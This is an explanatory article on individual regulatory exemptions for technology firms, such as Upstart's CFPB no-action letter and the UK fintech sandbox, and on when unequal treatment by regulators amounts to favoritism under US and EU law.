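# Equal Treatment and Favoritism in Individual Regulatory Exemptions for Technology Firms

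## What is an individual regulatory exemption, and why do agencies grant them to technology firms?

An individual regulatory exemption is a decision by a government agency to relax, suspend or speed up a rule for one named firm or product, while the rule stays in force for everyone else. Agencies have long granted such exemptions to pension funds, mines and transit systems. Over the past decade they have also granted them to technology firms, above all in finance and medicine, whose products often fit badly into older rules. An exemption lets a new product reach customers before anyone has rewritten the law. It can also leave two firms that do the same thing under different rules, which causes most of the argument about the practice.

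### One lender and three choices

Upstart, a California company, launched an online lending platform in 2014. Its software decides whether an applicant gets a loan and at what interest rate, within limits that partner banks set. Traditional models rely on a credit score, while Upstart's also uses education and employment history. By 2020 the model used more than 800 variables, according to an application Upstart (2020) filed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that oversees consumer lending.

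The relevant law was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, religion and several other characteristics. Regulators had long read the act, and the CFPB's Regulation B that implements it, to cover "disparate impact" as well as deliberate discrimination. Under that reading, a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking criterion that turns away one group more often than another, if the lender had no good business reason for it or could have met the same need in a less harmful way. The university an applicant attended is an obvious candidate for such a criterion. Regulators expected lenders to test their models for these effects but, as Upstart pointed out, had declined to say what test result would suggest a violation when the model uses AI.

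A regulator in this position can apply the rule as it stands. In practice, the regulator waits until an examiner or an enforcement lawyer objects to something, and the company, its banks and its investors have to guess how the rule applies in the meantime. This treats lenders equally, since they all have to guess, but cautious lenders may never launch, and a bolder one that guesses wrong harms its borrowers.

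Another choice is to change the rule for everyone. The CFPB did this much later, though not for Upstart's sake. A final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's online edition of the regulation. The agency had proposed the change in November 2025 and received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary that gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. That is quick for a federal rule. Changing a general rule treats competitors equally, but it affects much more than one new product. This change took a protection away from borrowers at every lender, whatever kind of model the lender used.

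The CFPB chose to relax the rule for Upstart. In a letter of September 14, 2017, the CFPB (2017) told the company that its staff had "no present intention" of recommending action against it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over its lending model. The letter applied for three years and covered only the model that Upstart had described, for one type of loan. It expressly excluded "any person other than Upstart." Staff could revoke the letter at any time for any reason, and it did not bind the agency or interpret the law. In return, Upstart agreed to report data on its lending. The CFPB published the letter and Upstart's request, but the compliance plan on which the letter depended stayed confidential.

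On paper this was a thin sort of favor. It was still one that no other lender had.

### Individual relief, class exemptions and changes of rule

Upstart's letter is an example of individual relief, also called a bespoke exemption. Any firm that meets published conditions can use a class exemption without requesting its own decision. US pension law, which forbids many dealings between a pension plan and people close to it, has both kinds. The Department of Labor's *Exemption Procedures under Federal Pension Law* reports about 50 class exemptions as of 2012, including one for employers that make interest-free loans to their own plans. An individual exemption under the same law covers only the parties it identifies.

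A change of rule goes further than either, because it alters the obligation itself and leaves nothing to be exempt from.

These categories overlap. Australia's financial regulator runs a "sandbox," but a firm that meets the criteria only has to notify the regulator before it starts testing, so some scholars prefer to call the scheme a class waiver. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a similar procedure, the "modification by consent." Under the FCA's *Waivers and modifications by consent*, eligible firms send a notice instead of filling in an application. Individual decisions can also become the basis for something like a class exemption. Under one US pension procedure, an applicant that cites two individual exemptions from the past five years for substantially similar transactions may get its own authorization in as few as 78 days.

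Repeated waivers are also a sign that the rule itself needs work. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that an agency consider revising a regulation after approving many similar waivers.

### The main instruments

A waiver is the oldest and simplest form of individual relief. In Britain, the FCA's *Waivers and modifications* explains, a waiver frees a firm from a rule, and a modification lets the firm comply with an amended version of it. Under the FCA's *SUP 8.3 Applying for a waiver*, the regulator must be satisfied that compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and that the waiver would not interfere with the regulator's own objectives. The statute behind this test, *Part 9A Rules and Guidance*, also allows the regulator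 to attach conditions to a waiver and to revoke it. American usage is looser. ACUS uses "waiver" for relief that Congress has expressly authorized and "exemption" for relief that rests on implied authority, but concedes that agencies use the words in various ways.

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which admitted firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed rules or closer guidance, usually with a cap on the number of customers. *The Sandbox Paradox* (Knight and Mitchell 2019), a working paper on the competitive effects of these programs, reports that the FCA opened the first one for financial technology in June 2016 and that Arizona became the first US state to follow, in 2018. What a firm receives depends on the regulator's powers. Arizona and Utah issue limited licenses, but a state's sandbox cannot protect a firm from federal agencies. The FCA can offer restricted authorization,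 waivers, individual guidance or a no-action letter.

A no-action letter, like the one Upstart received, is a statement by an agency or its staff that it does not intend to enforce a rule against a described activity. The rule does not change, and the strength of the promise varies. Upstart's 2017 letter stated only the staff's intention. Under the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), the director would have signed each letter, and the agency would have promised not to enforce the rule for two years, a promise the recipient could reasonably have relied on. The letter would not have stopped a state or a private plaintiff from suing. The CFPB withdrew the policy and 66 other guidance documents four months later, but called the move "not necessarily final," as PYMNTS reported in *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

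An expedited designation speeds up an agency's decision without changing the legal standard. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) breakthrough designation, which gives developers of promising drugs and devices closer contact with reviewers and faster handling. The product must still pass the FDA's ordinary review.

Clearance of a single product differs slightly from a waiver. The general rule bans selling without permission, and the agency lifts the ban for one product at a time. The FDA clears many medical devices this way after the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance is the normal route and few people consider it a privilege, but it is still a decision about one named product, and its timing can matter as much to a rival as any waiver.

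| Instrument | Who decides | What changes for the firm | How long it lasts | Does it bind the agency? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver (UK financial rules) | The financial regulator | A rule no longer applies, or applies in amended form | Until it expires or the regulator revokes it | Yes, while in force | Usually in full |
| Sandbox admission | A regulator or state official | Varies: a limited license, waived rules, closer guidance | A fixed test period | Depends on the relief; a state cannot bind federal agencies | Often the firm's name, seldom the guidance it gets |
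| No-action letter (CFPB, 2017) | Agency staff | Lower risk of enforcement; the rule stays the same | Three years, renewable | No | Yes, except for confidential parts |
| Breakthrough designation | FDA | Faster handling and more contact with reviewers | Until a marketing decision, unless the FDA withdraws it | No promise of approval | Not by the FDA during review, though firms often announce it |
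| Clearance of a single product (FDA devices) | FDA | Permission to sell one device | No fixed end | Yes, though the FDA can still act against an unsafe device | Yes |

### Why agencies use them

Agencies most readily justify an exemption by saying that the rule is older than the product. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018) gives drones as an example of a technology that demands this kind of flexibility. Aviation rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board will contain requirements that make no sense for aircraft without one, and enforcing those requirements to the letter would protect nobody.

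Often, though, the agency does not know whether the new product is harmless, which was closer to the CFPB's position in 2017. A model that uses education data might extend credit to people whose credit scores understate their ability to repay, or it might reproduce racial gaps in who attends which college. Individual relief lets the agency limit the damage if the product proves harmful. Sandboxes cap the number of customers, and some require the firm to set out how it will protect or compensate them. The CFPB used reporting conditions and an expiry date.

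Those conditions also help an agency learn before it writes a general rule. In announcing the letter, the CFPB said it expected Upstart's reports to improve its understanding of how alternative data affect access to credit. Upstart then reported every quarter. By its own figures, the model in 2019 approved 44% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at annual rates 4.79 percentage points lower. An agency that had only enforced the old rule would probably not have seen numbers like these. But an agency that learns from one exempted firm relies largely on that firm's account of its own product. Upstart had the most to gain from these figures, and it had built the "traditional model" used in the comparison.

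Agencies also grant individual exemptions because they are faster than general rules. Arizona and Utah give themselves 90 days to decide on a sandbox application, and the CFPB's 2019 sandbox policy aimed for 60. A general rule takes longer because the agency has to hear from everyone it affects. Individual relief therefore saves time partly by skipping the period in which competitors and consumer groups would have objected. The Department of Labor, however, must publish a proposed exemption and take comments even when the exemption is for a single applicant.

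Some governments also say openly that they want to attract business. Knight and Mitchell find this aim in the British, Arizona and Utah sandboxes. Unlike the other reasons, it has nothing to do with whether the rule fits the product. If a program's purpose is to help firms, it is harder to explain why one applicant deserved help and another did not.

### What a competitor loses

The basic worry about individual exemptions is that they can give one firm an advantage over its rivals. Suppose two lenders use the same kind of scoring software, and legal uncertainty costs each of them $3 million a year in lawyers, extra testing and more expensive capital. If an agency letter cuts one lender's cost to $1 million, that lender has an extra $2 million a year to spend on lower rates or more engineers. Its rival gets no such savings, even though it has done nothing wrong and may have the better product.

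Knight and Mitchell think the problem is inherent in sandboxes. A sandbox has to offer a real benefit or no firm will apply, and whatever helps a firm in a competitive market hurts its competitors. They do not conclude that sandboxes do more harm than good, since easier entry can also increase competition. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Upstart shed the risk of action by one federal agency, but it still had to test its model for discrimination and took on reporting duties that its rivals did not have.

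Favoritism is better treatment that the purpose of the rule cannot justify, whether or not anyone intended it or a court would call it favoritism. An agency has a reason to turn down a lender that keeps poor records of its losses. But if two lenders are alike in every way relevant to the rule, and one succeeds because its lawyer used to work at the agency, that is favoritism. To guard against this, the CFPB said in its 2025 policy that it would generally refuse applications from its own former attorneys.

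Entrenchment is an advantage over rivals that outlasts the regulatory relief that produced it. A firm in a sandbox can win customers while its competitor is still waiting for a full license, and many of those customers will stay after the competitor arrives. Machine learning may strengthen the effect. In its 2020 application, Upstart described a feedback loop in which more loans produce more data to train the model, and a better model leads to higher approval rates and lower interest rates. These presumably bring in more borrowers. A lender with a head start of two or three years could be hard to catch.

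Upstart's success after it received its letter may reflect a selection effect, which is a difference between recipients and other companies that existed before the relief and would have affected their results anyway. The CFPB noted in 2025 that other companies had similar models and that Upstart became a market leader after it received the letter. But Upstart had already been lending for three years when the letter was issued, and a company able to prepare a convincing application may well have been stronger than its rivals already. Selection effects are a problem for almost every claim about the benefits of individual relief.

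Even if the letter saved Upstart nothing in compliance costs, it could have helped through a certification effect, the gain a firm makes because investors or customers read a regulator's decision as a sign of quality. Upstart seems to have expected something similar. According to Banking Exchange's *CFPB grants first no-action letter*, Upstart's first application argued that regulatory certainty would make it easier to raise capital. The CFPB said at the time that the letter did not endorse any variable or technique, but by the agency's later account, outside observers appear to have taken it as an endorsement anyway.

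Finally, one firm's relief can help or hurt others, which economists call a spillover. No-action letters from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, formally apply only to the firms that receive them, but other firms read them to learn what the agency will tolerate, and so share some of the benefit. Spillovers can also be harmful, as when an exempted product fails badly and customers stop trusting similar products.

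An agency can create the same gap between competitors by delaying one of them. If two developers finish comparable products in the same week and both need a safety review before release, reviewers might clear one in ten days and take two months to clear the other. The first firm would gain a head start and the second would lose two months of sales, even though neither received an exemption. The US government's reviews of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could produce this result. The longer review may be justified if the second product differs in a way that is relevant to safety.

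## When is unequal treatment by a regulator favoritism?

When two companies ask for the same relief and only one gets it, the decision may be favoritism or may reflect a real difference between them. Telling which requires deciding which differences are relevant. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that a city with a few good flutes should give them to the best players rather than to those of noble birth, because birth has nothing to do with playing the flute. Lawyers usually shorten this idea to "treat like cases alike."

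The maxim that like cases should be treated alike is not enough to identify favoritism, because any two lenders are alike in some respects and different in others. H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the maxim is empty until someone says which respects matter. Peter Westen, an American law professor, argued in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982) that equality adds nothing even then. If a rule entitles both lenders to a letter and the agency gives it to only one, anyone can see that the agency has broken the rule without comparing the lenders.

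Westen's argument does not fit discretionary relief well. The CFPB could lawfully have refused both Upstart and an identical competitor. The competitor would have a complaint only if the agency helped Upstart and refused the competitor without good reason, and that complaint depends on comparing how the agency treated the two companies.

An agency and a disappointed company will often describe the same facts differently. The company might say that both applicants are lenders that use machine learning, while the agency says that only one of them tested its model on older borrowers. Both descriptions may be accurate, so the usual test is whether the difference between the applicants changes the likelihood or size of the harm that the rule exists to prevent.

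The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, reasoned this way about phones on aircraft. Its rules banned ordinary cellular phones in flight because they could interfere with other calls. In December 1998 it conditionally waived the ban for AirCell, a company with its own in-flight system. FCC staff found that interference "will most likely not occur" because AirCell's system used lower power and special antennas, according to *AT&T Wireless v. FCC* (2001), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. A company that wanted to sell ordinary handsets to the same passengers would have competed with AirCell but differed from it in the relevant respect, the risk of interference.

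### Two lenders with the same software

Suppose two lenders, Alder and Birch, buy the same scoring software and make the same kind of loan to similar borrowers. Both ask an agency for a no-action letter under a law against lending discrimination. Alder gets its letter and Birch does not. Alder has better lawyers, applied four months earlier and recently hired an official from the agency.

The role of Alder's lawyers is the hardest part to judge. Good lawyers gather evidence, such as a test showing that the software approves men and women with similar repayment records at similar rates. This evidence is directly relevant to the law's purpose, so an agency that has it for only one lender has some reason to treat the two differently. It is not a strong reason here, since a test of Alder's software also provides good evidence about Birch's. Good lawyers also write persuasively and know whom to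 call, but that doesn't make the loans fairer. The agency can separate these effects by telling Birch what its application lacks and letting it reapply. If the agency rejects Birch without explanation, Alder may well have won because of its lawyers.

Applying first has no bearing on whether a lender discriminates, but it can matter if the agency wants to learn from one closely watched trial before exposing more borrowers to the software. The agency then has to pick one firm, and the date of a complete application is at least hard to manipulate. This can justify making Birch wait until the trial ends, but not refusing Birch afterward. The justification for the wait also weakens the longer the trial lasts, because Alder is gaining customers and data in the meantime.

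Nothing in the law's purpose can justify helping Alder because it hired a former official. Alder might reply that the former official knew what evidence the agency would want and helped produce it. In that case, the agency should publish what evidence it wants so that Birch can produce it too.

Other differences could easily justify a refusal. Birch might keep poor records, or use the software for mortgages, where a wrong decision harms a borrower more. It is less clear whether size could justify one, because a large lender's mistakes harm more people, which is a reason for caution, but a large lender can also best afford the tests that would catch them. Laws often have more than one purpose, and an agency that wants to widen access to credit as well as prevent discrimination could reasonably rank the two lenders differently from one concerned only with discrimination.

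### The dispute over waivers

Some critics would prefer that agencies not make these comparisons at all. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) and developed it in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). His premise was that people can plan their lives only if they know in advance how the government will use its power. He added that legislators who write a general rule cannot foresee whom it will help or hurt, so they cannot easily use it to reward friends. An official who decides about a named company always knows who will benefit, and Hayek thought this kind of power was dangerous even when the official was honest.

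Hayek accepted that laws have to sort people into groups. He thought a distinction was acceptable if people inside and outside the group would both recognize it as justified. But legislators can word a law in general terms and still know who will benefit. In 1902 Germany set a lower tariff for large dappled mountain cattle reared at least 300 meters above sea level and grazed for a month in summer at 800 meters or higher. The tariff named no country, though Switzerland was the obvious beneficiary. An agency can write a class exemption in the same way, with published conditions that only one company meets.

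Richard Epstein's *Government by Waiver* (2011), a critique of modern US agencies, argues that a government that regulates an industry is a monopolist, like the only stagecoach company in an old town. The law required such companies to serve all customers on equal terms, and Epstein thinks the same duty should limit waivers. Selective waivers let an official hurt enemies while sparing friends, which the official could not do if they had to waive a condition for everybody or nobody.

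Epstein also thinks officials who can grant waivers will ask for something in return. A city may drop its demand for cheap apartments if the developer pays for a park. The FDA may drop one requirement for a drug if the company accepts advertising limits that are not in the statute. Companies seldom resist, because delay costs them more than the concession does.

Epstein's main example is health insurance. He reports that by early March 2011, the Department of Health and Human Services had granted 1,040 one-year waivers to organizations offering very basic health plans that could not meet the terms of the new Affordable Care Act. The recipients included Pepsico, Foot Locker and many local branches of the Teamsters union. Epstein asks what happened to employers without the resources or connections to apply. His question is fair, but answering it would require the number of refusals and some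 idea of who never applied, not just a count of successful applicants.

Epstein does not want to abolish waivers. He concedes that a large society will always produce hard cases, and that a waiver sometimes restores equality, such as when an employer sends one job applicant the forms a day late and extends that applicant's deadline by a day.

*In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the Harvard law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff, is about laws in which Congress lets an agency set aside central parts of a statute. The Department of Education did this with the No Child Left Behind Act, which set testing requirements for schools. Barron and Rakoff distinguish this power from "little waiver," a limited power to deal with the exceptional case. They observe that statutes go out of date and that a divided Congress often cannot revise them. Congress could instead give agencies vague instructions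 to regulate in the public interest, but agencies would then have even more discretion. Barron and Rakoff prefer a detailed statute with a power to waive it, because Congress has at least written down a standard against which others can judge the agency's choice. Peter Shane, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, agreed that such a standard should make it easier for courts to hold agencies to account.

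Barron and Rakoff attach conditions to this defense. An agency that waives a major statutory requirement needs explicit authority to do so. The agency should also explain why the waiver would serve the statute's purpose better than the original rule, unless Congress has set a different standard. A new administration's political views are not a sufficient reason. Anything the agency asks for in return must be relevant to the statute. Barron and Rakoff praise the education law, which listed ten kinds of requirement that the department could not waive and limited waivers to four years at a time, with extensions only for waivers that had worked. They criticize the REAL ID Act of 2005, which let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement in order to speed up construction of a border fence. The secretary did not have to give reasons, and courts could hear only constitutional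 objections.

Epstein has a strong reply that the duty to explain does little to prevent favoritism, because applications often have such distinctive facts that a regulator can justify unequal treatment even to a suspicious judge. The problem is worse for companies than for US states, the recipients that Barron and Rakoff mostly discuss, because companies compete for customers in a way that states seeking school waivers do not.

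Barron and Rakoff's best answer is to ask critics what they would do instead. Without a waiver, an agency has to apply a rule to companies the rule was never meant to cover, which treats unlike cases alike. Epstein's solution is a much smaller government with fewer rules to waive. In *Epstein's Best of All Possible Worlds*, a review of one of Epstein's later books, Mark Tushnet mocked him for finding that every plausible political theory leads to this conclusion. Epstein admits that this change will not happen soon, and that until it does, the best hope is wiser judges and officials.

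The two sides disagree less about relief for a single company than their titles suggest. Neither defends a waiver granted without a reason, and Epstein accepts some waivers that have one. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make agencies give honest reasons. In the United States, that job has largely fallen to the courts.

### What US courts require

US courts first ask whether the agency gave reasons. The leading case is *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969). WAIT, a Chicago radio station, had to go off the air at sunset because its frequency was reserved at night for stations that reached remote areas without local radio. It applied to broadcast at night with a directional antenna that would send its signal away from those areas. The FCC returned the application, in part because the proposal would break the rules.

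Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit found this absurd, since anyone who asks for a waiver is proposing to depart from a rule. He held that an agency must take a "hard look" at a well-supported application, and that the FCC's explanation had apparently crossed the line "from the tolerably terse to the intolerably mute." Leventhal also wrote that agencies should grant waivers only under a relevant standard, preferably one set out in a rule "that obviates discriminatory approaches." On this view, waivers support general rules, because an agency can enforce a rule more strictly if it can exempt the cases the rule does not fit.

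The dissenting judge thought the FCC had looked hard enough at WAIT's application. WAIT had conceded in it that its station would interfere with reception across about 70,700 square miles, and Chicago already had more than 25 AM stations. By the time the case returned to the D.C. Circuit in 1972, the FCC had given a better explanation, and the court upheld the refusal.

In *Northeast Cellular v. FCC* (1990), two companies complained that the FCC had given a waiver to a rival, Port Cell, whereas WAIT had complained of being refused one. The FCC had excused a flaw in the financial part of Port Cell's application for a cellular license, and the D.C. Circuit found that decision arbitrary. The court held that an agency may waive a rule when particular facts would make strict compliance "inconsistent with the public interest," but must explain what is special about those facts, so that it does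 not discriminate and later applicants know what to expect. According to the FCC, the court ordered it to disqualify Port Cell's application unless the agency could show that it had a waiver standard in mind when it made the decision, rather than one invented afterward.

Courts also ask whether an agency has been consistent. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, requires courts to strike down decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious," and unexplained inconsistency can qualify. Courts often cite *Independent Petroleum Association of America v. Babbitt* (1996) for this principle. Natural gas pipelines had signed contracts to pay producers for gas whether or not they took it. When prices fell, many pipelines paid lump sums to get out of these contracts. The Interior Department, which collects royalties on gas from federal and Indian land, charged royalties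 on the lump sums but not on ordinary payments for gas the pipelines had not taken. The court found no good reason for the distinction. About $120 million was in dispute, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Producers win take or pay royalties suit* (1996). But one of the three judges dissented, and two lower courts had reached opposite conclusions, which shows that even judges with the full record can disagree about whether two cases are alike.

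A later case is closer to that of Alder and Birch. Westar, an electric utility, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to accept corrected data after a deadline, and FERC refused. The D.C. Circuit (2007) noted that FERC had accepted a similar late correction from another utility. It held that an agency that makes an exception in one case must do the same in a similar case or point to "a relevant distinction." In *American Whitewater v. FERC*, the court threw out FERC's orders because the agency had not explained why it inconsistently applied its precedents on late requests to join a proceeding.

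Birch could rely on these rulings if the agency formally refused its application. But in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), as Barron and Rakoff recount, the Supreme Court let an agency adopt a new policy if it acknowledged the change and had good reasons for it. An agency that regretted its letter to Alder could properly refuse Birch for that reason. It would then have to explain why Alder should keep the letter.

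A company can also make a constitutional claim. Equal protection cases usually involve groups, such as races or sexes, but in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) the Supreme Court allowed a claim by a single person, a "class of one." Grace Olech had asked her village to connect her house to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, though it had asked other owners for 15 feet. The Court held that she could sue, without proving ill will, if the village had intentionally treated her differently from people in a similar situation and had no rational basis for doing so.

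Birch has almost no chance of winning this claim, because almost any plausible reason counts as a rational basis, and "Alder applied first" would probably be enough. The Court narrowed the claim further in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), which held that government employees cannot use it against their employer. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that some decisions depend on many subjective judgments about individuals, so some unequal treatment is unavoidable. His example was a police officer on a busy highway who stops one speeding driver and lets the others go. An agency weighing a new lending model usually has no standard as clear as the village's 15-foot rule in *Olech*. Lower courts have disagreed about how far Roberts's reasoning extends beyond employment.

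### Why competitors seldom win

A company that wants to challenge its rival's relief first needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency's decision caused and a court could remedy. Standing became easier to show after 1970, when the Supreme Court let sellers of data-processing services challenge a decision allowing banks into their business. Since then, courts have generally accepted that lifting a restriction on one company can injure its competitors. The challengers in *Northeast Cellular* had no trouble showing standing. It is harder to show when the harm is speculative, as it would be if Birch could only say that Alder might one day raise money more cheaply because of its letter.

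A claim can also fail because it is raised too early. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit rejected as premature a complaint that the FCC had excused technical flaws in one application but not in a competing one. But a company that waits for a final decision may find that its rival has already built the network.

Judges also defer to agencies, especially on technical questions. The D.C. Circuit (2002) found no merit in the challengers' claims and upheld an FCC order that let Fox buy ten television stations and gave it a two-year waiver of a rule against owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same market. To prove inconsistency, a competitor usually also has to know what the other company told the agency, some of which may be confidential, as Upstart's compliance plan was.

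If the relief is only a promise not to enforce a rule, a court may refuse to hear a competitor's challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had not approved. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. An agency has limited staff and has to choose its cases, much as a prosecutor does. The Court has also said repeatedly that people generally have no standing to demand that the government prosecute someone else.

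Congress can override the presumption against judicial review of non-enforcement by giving the agency standards for enforcement. Barron and Rakoff note that courts are also more willing to review a general policy of non-enforcement than a decision about one company, because a general policy in effect cancels the requirement for every case it covers and is clear enough for a court to assess. They also think courts should be able to review a waiver for a single company, because "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." A company with a waiver is obeying the law, whereas a company that an agency has decided to leave alone can still face a lawsuit later. This distinction is legally sound, but the commercial effect may be much the same if investors believe the agency will keep its word. An agency can therefore give a company a valuable advantage that its competitors can hardly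 challenge, and an individual no-action letter comes close to this.

Even a competitor with a good case may decide not to bring it. Epstein observes that a drug company with several applications before the FDA risks delays to the others if it sues over one. Winning may not help much either, because a court usually sends the matter back to the agency, which can withdraw the rival's relief or justify it better without giving the challenger anything. The court decided *Northeast Cellular* in March 1990, and the FCC was still issuing orders in the dispute in 1996.

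### The European test

European Union law's general principle of equal treatment forbids treating comparable situations differently without an objective justification. The claimant does not have to show bad motives. The leading case on experiments is *Arcelor* (C-127/07), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2008. The EU had set up a market in carbon dioxide emission permits that included steelmakers but left out the chemical and aluminum industries. Participation was mandatory for steelmakers, and Arcelor, a large steel company, argued that this was discrimination.

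The Court agreed that the industries were comparable because the scheme's purpose was to reduce greenhouse gases, and a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Whether steel and aluminum competed for the same customers mattered little. The EU's legislature therefore had to justify treating the industries differently, whereas a US company with a class-of-one claim has to show that no rational justification exists.

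Arcelor still lost, because the Court accepted that a new and complex scheme could start with some industries and add others as officials learned how it worked. But the legislature had to choose the industries by objective criteria that fitted the scheme's purpose, keep the burden on them proportionate, and review its choice at reasonable intervals. Miguel Poiares Maduro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had likewise argued that an experiment may treat people unequally only if it is temporary and selects them by objective criteria.

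The EU met the conditions with fairly ordinary facts. The chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, and including them would have made the new scheme much harder to run. Makers of aluminum and similar metals emitted 16.2 million tons of carbon dioxide in 1990, compared with 174.8 million for steel.

*Arcelor* was about a legislature choosing among whole industries, which is easier to defend than an agency choosing one company. Still, its conditions would resolve most of the dispute between Alder and Birch. The agency could run its trial with Alder alone if it had chosen Alder by an objective criterion, such as the date of a complete application, and set a date to reconsider Birch. Hiring a former official would not qualify. The length of the trial would remain a problem. The EU extended its scheme to aluminum and parts of the chemical industry only in 2013, eight years after steelmakers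 had joined.

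## Do fintech sandboxes give the firms admitted a lasting advantage?

The best evidence on how much a firm gains from going first in a regulator's trial comes from Britain, where two groups of economists have tracked the firms that entered the FCA's sandbox for financial technology, or fintech. Both found that these firms did better than similar firms outside the sandbox, but they disagree about whether the sandbox was the reason.

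### How the British sandbox works

A firm applies online, and FCA staff check the application against five criteria. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely innovative and benefit consumers. The firm must also be ready to test it on real customers and need the FCA's help to do so. The FCA aims to give a first answer in two to three weeks. Applications that pass go to a panel of senior officials, who take another 8 to 12 weeks. Applicants that fail the first check get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal.

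An accepted firm gets a case officer and spends about four weeks preparing its test. If it needs a license, it applies for a restricted one that covers only the agreed test. The FCA expects most tests to be small, with a limited number of customers, and six months is the normal length. The firm then has three months to submit a final report. If it wants to carry on, it must ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its license. Admission is therefore a supervised route to an ordinary license.

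The FCA admitted firms in cohorts until August 2021, when it switched to year-round applications, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*. Getting in has become harder. The FCA accepted 166 of 501 applications to its first seven cohorts, or about a third, according to figures it released under freedom of information law (FCA, 2026). In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142, although some of those applications may still have been awaiting a decision.

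The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* count "numerous examples of similar innovations" against an applicant. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two lenders from the previous section, apply a year apart. Once Alder's product is on the market, Birch's identical product looks less innovative, so the FCA is more likely to refuse Birch. Knight and Mitchell note that Utah's sandbox instead counts a competitor's participation in an applicant's favor.

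The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance data for 2025/26, reports that 58% of declined applications fell short on the innovation criterion and 59% on the need for support. The FCA can reasonably defend turning away a latecomer with a familiar product, because that firm faces fewer unresolved legal questions and can use the ordinary licensing route. This is fair if the early firms' tests settled those questions for everyone, but less fair if only those firms and their case officers know the answers.

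### Money raised after admission

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Entry also increased survival and patenting.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the method in detail. The researchers used PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, to follow British fintech firms from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. By then the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five cohorts. The researchers kept 56 of them after removing firms with missing data and eight that belonged to large or listed groups.

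Their main comparison is between firms that entered the sandbox in different cohorts. Suppose one firm entered in November 2016 and another in July 2018. Both eventually satisfied the FCA, so they are probably more alike than a sandbox firm and a random start-up. If the first firm's funding rose in 2017 and the second firm's did not, the sandbox is a plausible cause. The researchers found that firms in different cohorts were broadly similar in age and in whether they already had revenue. They also found that firms about to enter had not been raising more money than firms that would enter later.

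As a second check, Cornelli and colleagues compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never entered but resembled them in age, industry, location and a few other respects. The result was again about 15%.

Firms in the sample raised money in only about 6% of quarters, and entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50%. If deals stayed the same size, the average amount raised should also have risen by about half, but the estimated rise was only 15%. The gap is probably due partly to the statistical method. The researchers used logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, they added one to every amount. With so many zeros in the data, the resulting percentage depends partly on whether amounts are measured in dollars or millions of dollars. A different type of model, designed for data with many zeros, also showed a positive effect, so the direction of the result is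 more reliable than its size. The researchers' estimate that entry was worth $700,000 is similarly uncertain in size, because it is 15% of the average deal of $4.7 million, and a few enormous deals raised that average.

The effect appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and disappeared after about two years. The data follow only the first two cohorts for that long, so the evidence that it disappeared comes from few firms. Even if it did, the advantage may have lasted, because a firm that raises extra money in its first year still has whatever it bought with the money in its third, including customers.

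Selection is the main threat to these findings. The method removes constant differences between firms, such as a gifted founder, but not changes that happen at the same time as entry. The FCA admits firms when they are ready to test with real customers, which is also when a start-up is likely to be looking for investors. A firm due to enter 18 months later may not have a product to show them yet. In that case, funding would jump at entry even if the sandbox had no effect, and the problem wouldn't show up in earlier trends.

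The survival result is also hard to interpret because a firm that entered in 2018 must have survived 2017, which makes later entrants an unfair comparison for earlier ones. The remaining comparison is with firms that never entered, where unseen differences in quality are hardest to rule out. Raw closure figures don't help much either. The news site AltFi found that 22% of the 108 firms in the first six cohorts had gone out of business, according to EMARKETER's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator’s sandbox have collapsed*, but its count had no comparison group.

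### Why investors might have paid more

If the sandbox did help, it could have done so by signaling a firm's quality to investors or by making it cheaper to comply with the rules. The difference matters to rivals because an agency can share its guidance with everyone, but admission loses its value as a sign of quality if every firm is admitted.

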